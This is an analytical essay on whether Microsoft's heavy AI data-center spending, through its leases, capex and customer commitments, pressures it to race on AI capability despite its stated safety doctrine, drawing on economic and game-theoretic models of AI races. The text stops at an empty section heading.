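# Whether Microsoft's AI Data-Center Spending Commits It to Racing Whatever Its Safety Doctrine Says

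## Microsoft's AI spending, its safety doctrine and the meaning of lock-in

Microsoft is an American technology company that sells the Windows operating system, the Office programs and, increasingly, computing power. Its cloud service, Azure, lets customers run software over the internet on Microsoft's machines instead of buying their own. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at the largest scale and rent out their computing power. AI has made this business far more expensive. The Fortune article *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) put the expected 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta at more than $700 billion, most of it for data centers.

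Microsoft has also stated a limit on what it should build. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, told the news outlet Axios in December 2026, "If we can't align it, we should not build it," as reported in International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). Aligning an AI system roughly means making it care enough about people not to harm them. Such a promise is easy to keep until its condition is met, and it is unclear whether Microsoft could still keep it after spending well over $100 billion a year on machines that have to earn revenue.

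### What Microsoft builds and who uses it

A data center is a building full of processors, with the power supply and cooling to run them. The processors relevant here are CPUs, which handle general computing, and GPUs, which perform most of the computation for training and running AI models. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had added 88 data centers in twelve months and was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years. It calls its family of very large AI data centers Fairwater, and the first is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

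Microsoft's customers and its own products share these machines. Businesses of every kind rent Azure capacity, and many use it to run AI models from a catalog of more than 11,000. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also rents capacity. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has the right to use its models in Microsoft products. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that much, according to Herrera. Microsoft's own products run on the machines too, chiefly Copilot, an AI assistant for which companies had bought more than 30 million paid seats by July 2026. So do the MAI models, which Suleyman's division builds itself, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft sells.

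OpenAI and Anthropic make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Microsoft told investors that nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. But Microsoft's cloud revenue includes Office subscriptions and part of LinkedIn, so OpenAI and Anthropic may well take a much larger share of the AI processors than of the revenue.

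Microsoft describes much of this capacity as fungible, meaning that it can move computing power between customers and between kinds of work. A processor that runs Copilot in the morning might serve an Azure customer in the afternoon. A machine with many possible uses does not tie its owner to one of them, as a single-purpose machine would.

### How much money, and what the terms mean

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so the quarter from July to September 2026 belongs to fiscal 2027. Capital expenditure in that quarter was $45.2 billion, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expects about $170 billion for calendar 2026. In January 2025, Microsoft said it planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in fiscal 2025. The two annual figures are not exactly comparable, because the earlier one covered only AI data centers and a July-to-June year, but they show the rough scale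 of the growth.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years. Microsoft divides it into two classes. Short-lived assets are the processors and servers that it replaces after a few years. Long-lived assets are land, buildings, power equipment and long leases. Hood described these as supporting the business for fifteen years and beyond, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm that follows the company. In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft spent about half of its capex on each class. By the quarter to June 2026, the short-lived share had risen to roughly two thirds.

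The difference affects how easily Microsoft could change course. Hood has said that the company buys processors to match the length of customer contracts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, which covered the October 2025 results. If customers stop signing contracts, Microsoft can stop ordering processors, and the ones it already owns wear out within a few years. But data center leases can run for up to 20 years.

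Microsoft's headline capex figure also depends on how its leases are classified. Accountants call a lease a finance lease if it covers most of a building's useful life, because it then resembles a purchase. Otherwise they call it an operating lease, which resembles ordinary rent. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases but not operating leases. In July 2026 the company raised its estimate of how long its data centers last from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years but only three fifths of one that lasts 25, so many future leases will count as operating leases instead of finance leases. As BTW Media explained, this change alone cut the capex forecast for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion, even though Microsoft planned to build just as much as before.

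A second drop in the numbers is not evidence of restraint either. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) noted that the September quarter's $45.2 billion was below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and expected more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

Some of Microsoft's commitments do not appear in capex. An uncommenced lease is one that Microsoft has signed but whose term has not begun, typically because the landlord is still building. Such leases came to $329.1 billion at the end of June 2026. They are not yet liabilities on the balance sheet, though Microsoft is already committed to them. Microsoft also gets capacity from neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI processors, often to hyperscalers.

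Microsoft also holds commitments from its customers. Its remaining performance obligation, or RPO, is revenue that customers have contracted for and Microsoft has not yet earned. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put the commercial part at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, a total that covers every kind of business contract, including Office subscriptions. RPO tends to reassure investors, because customers have already promised to pay for much of what Microsoft is building. But it also obliges Microsoft to deliver the service, and if the company stopped, it would forfeit the income and might owe compensation as well. As of June 2026, the contracts in RPO had an average duration of 2.3 years, far shorter than a 20-year lease, and Microsoft is betting that customers will renew when they end.

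### The safety doctrine

Microsoft's safety doctrine is its public position that advanced AI must stay contained, aligned and under human control, and that nobody should build it otherwise. Its main text, Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), argues for highly capable AI that remains subordinate to people and promises that Microsoft is "not building a superintelligence at any cost." Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human performance. Since then, the company has added a code of conduct for its models and updated its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how it assesses models for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety.

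Microsoft had little occasion to hold itself back before it published the doctrine, because its agreement with OpenAI already restricted its AI work. Until the autumn of 2025, that agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all tasks, and capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported. Once a new agreement lifted those limits, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team under his leadership and published the doctrine on the same day.

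Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as an attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. Albergotti (2025) wrote in Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was joining the race but would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but in the same essay he admits to "immense competitive pressure" and to a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster than careful ones. He therefore already grants that Microsoft could fall behind by keeping to his doctrine.

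Suleyman's promise about what "we" should not build is ambiguous. "We" could mean Microsoft or the whole industry. "Build" most naturally covers the MAI models, but it is much less clear that it covers a model that OpenAI or Anthropic builds and Microsoft only hosts, sells or puts into Copilot. An uncontrollable model from a partner would be no safer than one Microsoft built itself.

### Three claims that people run together

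People who say that the spending commits Microsoft to a race may have any of three things in mind:

1. The spending creates pressure to earn money from the data centers.
2. The spending creates pressure to advance the capability of AI models.
3. The spending creates pressure to advance capability even when Microsoft's own doctrine requires it to stop.

Microsoft is clearly under pressure to earn a return on its AI spending. Of its $41 billion of capital expenditure in the quarter to June 2026, about $27 billion went on short-lived assets. If those assets last five years, for example, that one quarter's purchases will cost Microsoft about $5.5 billion a year whether or not anyone uses them. In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft warns shareholders that its investments in AI and cloud infrastructure will keep raising operating costs and may reduce its margins.

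This puts pressure on Microsoft to advance capability only if customers won't fill the data centers unless the models keep improving, or will leave for a rival whose models have improved more. If so, Microsoft has a financial reason to race, that is, to advance capability at a pace set by its rivals instead of by what it can show to be safe. If not, it could fill its data centers with older, cheaper models and still get its money back. For example, a hospital that uses Copilot to write up its notes pays for computing power this year, and that payment doesn't depend on a better model next year.

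A company under strong pressure to advance might still stop when it had to. An airline that has borrowed heavily for its aircraft wants them in the air every day, but it may still ground one with a cracked wing. The debt has locked the airline in only if it leads the airline to fly the cracked aircraft. Lock-in here means that past commitments make changing course so costly that Microsoft will not do it, even when its own principles call for it. Only the last claim on the list describes lock-in that would override the doctrine. Evidence that Microsoft badly needs revenue or wants better models does not establish that claim.

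Blaming the spending for a broken promise also requires showing that the spending commitments made it more expensive for Microsoft to stop. Microsoft might break its promise out of ambition, or from fear that a rival would build the same system first, and a company that rented all its processors by the week could have those motives too.

### A test for lock-in

A hypothetical case separates the three claims. If Microsoft judged a model uncontrollable while demand for AI was strong, what would stopping cost, and could the company bear it?

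The condition about demand is important. On the July 2026 call, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, and Hood answered that if demand changed, "you just slow down" the purchase of processors. She was describing a slump, when cutting orders makes sense on both financial and safety grounds and so shows nothing about a company's principles. Following the doctrine would be expensive when customers were waiting for capacity. Microsoft is in that situation, according to Hood, who said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply.

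As for the cost, money that Microsoft has already paid does not belong in the sum. It is gone whether the company stops or carries on. What counts is what Microsoft would still owe on leases and orders it could no longer put to use, the revenue it would lose, and any compensation due to customers it failed to serve. Fungible capacity lowers all of these, since processors that no longer train or run the dangerous model can do other work. (Executives do sometimes throw good money after bad, so past spending may weigh on their minds more than it should. That would be a reason to doubt their judgment, and it would not make stopping any more expensive.)

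The answer also depends heavily on whose model it is, and a company could easily pass the test with its own unreleased model but fail it with a supplier's model that customers already use. If the uncontrollable model were an MAI model still in training, Microsoft would lose the work done on it and whatever sales it expected. Microsoft books the cost of training AI under research and development, which came to $35.6 billion in fiscal 2026 across the whole company, including Windows and Xbox, so the cost of one abandoned model would be only part of that. If it were an OpenAI or Anthropic model already running in Copilot and in thousands of customers' systems, withdrawing it would reduce revenue from Copilot and from Azure, which brought in $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter alone.

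Whether Microsoft could bear the cost depends partly on its finances. In fiscal 2026 it made $155.2 billion in operating income and took in $182.9 billion in cash from its operations. At the end of the year it held $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had contractual obligations of $743.8 billion, about two thirds of them due after June 2027. A company with those profits could survive a very large loss, but boards refuse many losses that their companies could survive. A loss that Microsoft could afford but would never accept would lock it in as firmly as one it couldn't survive.

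## The case that the spending commits Microsoft to racing

The argument that Microsoft's spending forces it to race has four links:

1. Microsoft must fill the capacity it has built.
2. To fill it, Microsoft needs demand to keep growing.
3. Demand will keep growing only if the models keep getting better.
4. If Microsoft needs better models badly enough, that need will override its safety doctrine.

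The spending commits Microsoft to racing only if four claims are all true. The first, that Microsoft must fill its capacity, is ordinary economics. The second, that it needs growing demand, follows from arithmetic, at least while the company builds this fast. The third, that customers will buy more only if models improve, is a conjecture about the market. The fourth, that the safety doctrine will then give way, is a conjecture about how a few executives would behave under pressure.

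### Why Microsoft would rather sell cheaply than leave servers idle

Suppose Microsoft buys servers for $10 billion. Microsoft writes off servers and network equipment in equal yearly amounts over two to six years, according to its annual report. Over six years, these servers cost $1.67 billion a year whether they are busy or idle. Suppose also that running them costs $0.3 billion a year, mostly for electricity, and that Microsoft avoids this cost if it switches them off. Its yearly result then depends on revenue as follows, in billions of dollars:

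| Revenue | Running cost | Write-off | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 0 | 1.67 | −1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | −1.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.67 | −0.97 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | +0.53 |

Microsoft needs $1.97 billion a year in revenue to break even, but any revenue above $0.3 billion is better than switching the servers off. The write-off is the same in every row, so it does not affect the choice. Until July 2022, Microsoft assumed its servers would last four years instead of six, according to the financial research firm Hudson Labs. Over four years, the write-off would be $2.5 billion a year, but the case for running the servers would be just as strong.

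A company with many servers will cut its prices before it lets them stand idle. That puts it under pressure to sell, but not yet to race, because older models can fill the servers too. Selling can even get in the way of racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that serving customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips, so a processor in use for Copilot is not training a new model. The exception is a customer such as OpenAI, which may rent the processor to train one.

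The calculation comes closer to racing once Microsoft's rivals make it too. Amazon and Google also own servers that they would rather rent out cheaply than switch off. If there were ever too many servers, each company would gain by undercutting the others until the price approached the running cost, at which point nobody would recover the $10 billion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of current AI, expects something like this. He compared the hyperscalers to airlines, "hobbled by small margins, intense competition, high expenses," as Fortune (2026) reported. Marcus was writing about poor returns and not about safety, but his comparison suggests a motive for racing. A company can escape a price war by selling something its rivals can't match, and a better model is an obvious candidate. (It isn't the only one. A bank may pay extra for security, or simply because its staff already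 use Office.)

### Why economists treat capacity as a commitment

Economists have long argued that building something can bind the builder. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its option to retreat, because its opponents will then believe its threats. A factory can serve the same purpose. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course explained that a company that has built one is "not going to unbuild the factory," so its competitors know it can produce cheaply from then on.

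Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, turned this into a model of two companies. An established company chooses how much capacity to build, and a potential rival then decides whether to enter the market. The established company pays only running costs for each extra unit until it reaches capacity, while the rival has to pay for capacity as well. In the server example, Microsoft can supply a year's computing for $0.3 billion, while a newcomer that has not yet bought its servers would pay $1.97 billion. The rival can see that Microsoft would keep producing at prices that would ruin a newcomer, so it may stay out.

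Whether the rival enters depends on its costs. If it would lose money however much capacity the established company had, the established company can ignore it. If it would make money even against the largest capacity the established company would actually use, nothing will keep it out. Between these two cases, the established company can deter the rival by building more. In all of them the established company ends up using everything it has built, according to lecture slides on the model from the University of Ferrara. The economist Michael Spence suggested in 1977 that a company might hold spare capacity purely as a threat. In Dixit's model that threat is not always credible, because the company would not want to use the spare capacity if a rival did enter.

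This is good support for the claim that Microsoft must fill the capacity it builds. But Dixit assumes a single round of decisions, no delay between ordering capacity and using it, and a steady stream of profits, none of which describes Microsoft very well. The spending also hasn't deterred competitors, if Microsoft ever intended it to. Amazon and Google were already in the market, and so many neoclouds have entered since that Microsoft itself rents from them. The commitment in Dixit's model is to a quantity of output. Applied to Microsoft, the model implies a commitment to supply a lot of computing power, but it doesn't address how capable the AI running on it should be.

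Pankaj Ghemawat's book *Commitment* (1991) argues that companies stick to their strategies for so long largely because they own assets that are durable, specialized and hard to sell. Data center buildings are durable, and one designed for dense racks of AI processors has few other uses. The processors last only a few years, though, and they can run an old model as easily as a new one. By Ghemawat's criteria, Microsoft is strongly committed to the AI computing business but much less committed to any particular kind of model.

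### Why Microsoft might need better models

Microsoft plans to double its capacity in two years. If prices and efficiency stay the same, customers will have to use about 41 percent more computing each year to keep it full. Azure revenue grew by 48 percent in the September 2026 quarter, so demand is keeping up for now. But that growth rate gets harder to sustain as Azure gets larger, and better software lets each processor serve more customers, so Microsoft has to find even more customers.

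Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that today's uses of AI can pay for the data centers. In a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that one of the main sources of the money would be AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply (Fortune, 2025). When an interviewer asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton said no, adding that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor" (Fortune, 2025). The article named Microsoft among the biggest spenders. If Hinton is right, Microsoft probably needs more capable models, because an AI that replaces an accountant has to be much more reliable than one that helps an accountant write emails. Hinton didn't say that this would make Microsoft break a safety promise.

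A second argument starts from how little AI can profitably do at present. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that companies could automate only about 5 percent of tasks cost-effectively at current prices. If that is roughly right, Dubach argues, the revenue that the hyperscalers' budgets assume will not appear. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also objects that the spending rests on projected demand rather than demonstrated need. One way to close the revenue gap is to build models that can do more of the tasks. But Acemoglu's estimate depends on prices, so cheaper computing would also close some of the gap, even if the models did not improve. Azure's recent growth also suggests that the gap is smaller than these critics feared, at least for Microsoft.

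The software blog Tech Trenches, written by a consultant, comes closest to describing how the spending could lead to racing. It reports that large technology companies now press their engineers to "ship AI features that justify already-committed infrastructure." This is one observer's impression, and even if it is accurate, it only shows pressure to use the infrastructure. Microsoft could add AI features throughout Excel without advancing the frontier.

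The four-link argument could also fail before it reaches the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies may sharply cut spending on scaling if their AI investments fail to earn revenue. It estimates that the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing and that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A company with half-empty data centers might spend $10 billion on a better model in the hope of filling them, or it might equally decide that it has lost enough money on AI. The argument requires the first response, but we can't predict from economics alone which one Microsoft would choose.

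### How rivalry wears down caution

Even if Microsoft does need better models, it would still have to want them enough to build one that it couldn't control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest theoretical model of why a developer might take such a risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

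Take the case in which no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, the team is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

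*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. More surprisingly, knowledge makes things worse. When the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind has the most reason to cut corners.

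Microsoft fits this model badly in one respect. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and sells Anthropic's models, so it profits when either succeeds, and its *e* should be low toward them and is presumably higher toward Google. The more serious problem for the four-link argument is that the model leaves out data-center ownership. A team that rented its computers by the hour would cut safety as much as one that had spent $100 billion on them. The model therefore helps explain why competitors become less careful, but it gives no reason to blame the spending.

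Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, observe that the teams in such a race choose only once and cannot watch each other and respond. In their model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so a firm that stops can keep selling what it has. This assumption fits Microsoft, which could stop training a dangerous model and still earn money from older ones.

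When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm carries on whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would like to stop, but only if the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives who seem to be in that position. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that a pause would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

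If the two firms can see each other stop, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. But if each thinks it likely enough that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The spending could create that belief, a role it lacks in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the one Schelling had in mind. A company that spends $170 billion in a year on data centers and equipment may convince its rivals that it will never hold back, and they will then see no point in holding back themselves. This is only a guess, because the data centers can also serve Copilot, so building them is weak evidence about whether their owner would abandon a dangerous model.

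### How the doctrine might give way

Suleyman has promised not to build AI that "we can't align." Somebody has to decide when that condition applies, and commercial pressure can affect the decision without anyone openly breaking the promise. If a new model failed a safety test, the team could retrain it, release it to fewer customers, or argue that the test was too strict, and each of these might be reasonable. But if customers are waiting and servers are ready, the executives in charge have a motive to conclude that the model is controllable, and they may sincerely believe it. This is how the need for better models would most plausibly override the doctrine.

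Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a reason to worry about that judgment. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the danger from getting ahead of safety research is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two evenly matched firms permanently at the pace of that research. A company that wrongly persuades itself that the danger is low will therefore race when it should have stopped.

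The year before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman himself argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023, with Michael Bhaskar) that commercial incentives make AI hard to restrain. Its publisher, Penguin, describes a wave of new technologies driven by "overwhelming political and commercial incentives." A summary by Readingraphics lists profit, geopolitical competition and open research among five forces that make the wave hard to contain. The blog survival8, paraphrasing the chapter on incentives, concludes that the option of refusing to build a technology is largely illusory.

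That conclusion goes further than Suleyman does. He writes that "the wave can be slowed," if only for a while and in certain fields, in a passage quoted by a review in Issues in Science and Technology. He also recommends that companies combine a higher purpose with the pursuit of profit. So he thinks profit pushes companies forward but they can sometimes resist it. Profit is also a much broader incentive than the need to recover money spent on data centers. Suleyman is well placed to know whether Microsoft's doctrine will come under commercial pressure, and his book supports the view that it will. But the book doesn't show that the data centers add to that pressure.

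Pressure to race could reach Microsoft's executives through investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the milder claim that quarterly pressure to show progress leaves public companies little room for safety work that takes months or years. Microsoft is less exposed to this pressure than a company that depends on a single model, since it earns most of its profit from established businesses. Its investors would probably forgive the loss of one MAI model more readily than a lower forecast for Azure. But Microsoft has spent heavily in expectation of growth, and a safety decision that threatened that growth would be hard to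 explain to investors.

### The objection that rational firms ignore sunk costs

A rational company ignores sunk costs, the money it can't get back, so the billions Microsoft has already spent should not affect whether it builds a dangerous model.

This objection is a good one against the cruder versions of the argument, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to fill servers. The calculation about idle servers already leaves out the $10 billion. Microsoft runs the servers because that money is already spent and running them costs little. Anyone who expects Microsoft to sell computing at almost any price above running cost is assuming that it behaves rationally.

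Some of the committed money is future rent rather than sunk cost. Microsoft will owe this rent whether or not it stops, and fixed payments of this kind can make a company more willing to gamble. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm keeps developing roughly as long as another year of work would raise its profit by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. If a firm earns $100 billion a year and another year of development would add $5 billion, it will accept a risk of up to 5 percent. If it must pay $40 billion of that profit in rent, the same $5 billion is 8.3 percent of the remaining $60 billion, so it will accept a risk of up to 8.3 percent. The firm has less to lose because a disaster would end its rent along with its profits.

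Fudenberg and Koh don't include rent in their model, but adding it gives a rough estimate of how much the leases matter. Spread over fifteen years, Microsoft's uncommenced leases come to about $22 billion a year, compared with operating income of $155.2 billion in fiscal 2026. By the same reasoning, they would raise the risk that Microsoft would accept by about a sixth, for example from 5 percent to 5.8 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because the leased buildings would still earn money from other work. The leases therefore increase the risk Microsoft would accept, but not by enough to make a careful company reckless.

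Executives might also act irrationally. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw reported an experiment in which students played executives dividing money between a company's divisions. Those who had chosen an investment that turned out badly put more money into it than those who had inherited someone else's bad choice. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. If it affects real executives, at Microsoft it should be strongest in the people who approved the spending.

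The finding has not held up well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants instead put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT, which tracks replications, lists a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support.

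Staw's effect also requires a failing course of action, and Microsoft's data centers are not failing while customers queue for capacity. If escalation did occur, it would more likely involve the dangerous model itself, because the executives deciding whether to give it up would have championed it for a year, and that could happen even at a company with no data centers.

### The objection that rivalry causes both the spending and the racing

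Perhaps Microsoft spends heavily because it is competing with Amazon and Google, and would race for the same reason. If so, cutting the spending would not make Microsoft more careful.

Investors and the trade press mostly explain the spending this way. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes the cloud business as a "ruthless oligopoly" whose members can't risk waiting to see how AI develops. According to R&D World, a company that invests heavily and finds too little demand loses money but can say it did what everyone else was doing, while one that holds back and finds plenty of demand may fall behind for years. If executives fear falling behind more than wasting money, they will all spend, even if they would all have preferred to spend less.

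There is also some evidence that rivalry leads people to take risks even when they have no investment to recover. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants to play a simple race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback at the end. Other things being equal, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it.

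The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses was supported, so both findings are exploratory. People playing for small stakes are also in a very different position from a board of directors. Still, the players copied each other's risks even though they had no servers to pay for.

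Gan tries to measure how much rivalry matters. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on the computing power they devote to research. The contest for first place accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit if full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. The rest of the difference arises because each laboratory ignores most of the danger it creates for others. These shares are averages, because the results depend on which of the two causes is removed first.

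But Gan starts by assuming that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, then works out how strong the contest must be to explain that. Other motives account for less than a tenth of the pressure, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The numbers therefore illustrate how much rivalry might matter but don't measure it. The model also can't settle whether spending causes racing, because in it computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories decide, and revenue from customers doesn't affect their choices.

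Microsoft's history supports the objection. In fiscal 2025 it planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers while its agreement with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. That spending did support a race, since OpenAI used much of the capacity, but it didn't require Microsoft itself to race. Microsoft set up its superintelligence team after that agreement changed, when it already had the data centers.

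Even if rivalry came first, the spending could still make its effects worse. The future rent Microsoft owes could make it somewhat harder to leave a race, though the estimate above suggests that rent is small for a company of its size. The data centers also make a race faster. In Gan's model, a laboratory that quadruples its research computing power doubles its pace at any given level of capability. Microsoft's spending may therefore affect how quickly it could advance, if it chose to race, more than whether it has to race.

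## The case that Microsoft can slow the spending when it chooses

Microsoft's management says it can reduce the spending. Its fullest explanation came on the July 2026 earnings call, when Hood answered the question about overbuilding by giving three reasons the company could slow its purchases.

### How Hood says Microsoft would slow down

Hood's first reason was that the processors, which are the largest part of the cost, arrive fairly soon after Microsoft orders them, so the company can gauge demand before it buys. She called this the ability to "late bind" the expensive components, a programmers' term for leaving a choice open until the program runs.

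Hood called the investment in land and construction "actually quite flexible" and said it was a smaller share of the total. Microsoft can put off a building, or finish it and install the processors in stages.

Her third reason was that the customers come from many countries and industries. Because the capacity is fungible, Microsoft can give the banks' share to hospitals or to Copilot if banks cut back. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella made a similar point in October about the few customers that buy capacity in bulk. He said Microsoft might sell them some if the price was right, and would otherwise be patient and build up its broader business.

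The point about processors is the strongest of the three, at least for orders Microsoft has not yet placed. The point about customers is weaker, because having customers in many industries protects Microsoft when one industry cuts back but not when they all do. Microsoft also has more flexibility with a building it postpones than with one it has already leased.

Events since then offer some support. Despite the late deliveries in the September 2026 quarter, Azure grew faster than Microsoft had expected, partly because its engineers found unused capacity in machines it already had. So a short delay may cost little. But Microsoft didn't choose that delay, and Hood expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. (Microsoft did choose to drop some planned data-center leases in 2025.)

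### Nadella and the railway panic of 1873

Nadella added that everyone at Microsoft was reading Liaquat Ahamed's *1873* and called it "the book to be read." Ahamed describes how a boom in American railway building ended in a panic. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Ahamed (2026) recounts that Jay Cooke's bank closed in September 1873 after putting its depositors' money into an unfinished railway. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and almost no new lines were being built.

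Nadella's lessons were practical ones about choosing the right products, selling to many kinds of customer and "run[ning] an efficient railroad." Ahamed thinks Nadella missed the main lesson. In an interview with Thompson (2026), *The New Book That Scares Big Tech*, he said that each hyperscaler may be careful while all of them together still build too much, because each is trying to be first. He thinks this makes overbuilding close to inevitable.

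This is a good objection to the idea that care prevents a glut, but a weaker one to Hood's claim about what Microsoft could do once a glut arrived. Cooke's example is a bigger problem for her claim. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million of the $100 million he had promised, and less than a third of the planned track was in place. He could have stopped there, but he was unwilling to and used his own bank's money to keep the railway going. Microsoft is much safer because it pays for most of its building out of its own profits, but its flexibility also helps only if its executives are willing to use it.

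### Why it pays to decide late

Economists call the kind of flexibility Hood describes a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment or abandon one later. The name comes from finance, where a stock option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner can wait, then buy if the share rises or let the option expire if it falls.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out what such a right is worth when a company can't get its money back. The usual rule is to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost. McDonald and Siegel showed that this is too hasty, because investing today gives up the chance to learn more first. If the cost is *F*, the company should wait until the benefits reach

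*V*\* = *F* × *ε* / (*ε* − 1),

where *ε* is the positive solution of ½*σ*²*ε*(*ε* − 1) + *αε* = *r*. Here *σ*² measures how much the value of the benefits fluctuates, *α* is the rate at which it tends to grow, and *r* is the interest rate.

If *σ*² = 0.02, *r* = 0.02 and expected growth is zero, then *ε* is 2, and the company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost if the company is free to wait.

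Competition makes waiting much less valuable. In McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper, the benefits of investing tend to shrink for a company that expects rivals to enter its market. If they shrink by 5 percent a year, the right to wait is worth only 6.3 cents on the dollar, and by the paper's formula the company should invest once the benefits are about 1.2 times the cost. Hyperscalers are probably closer to this case. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes their spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers.

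Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach into a general account of how companies invest. (Avinash Dixit also wrote the model in which capacity deters a rival, but commitment is an advantage in that model and a drawback here.) Large projects often come in stages, and Trigeorgis's *Real Options* treats the money spent on each stage as the price of an option on the next. A data center fits this description well because the building lets Microsoft install processors without obliging it to.

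### A worked example

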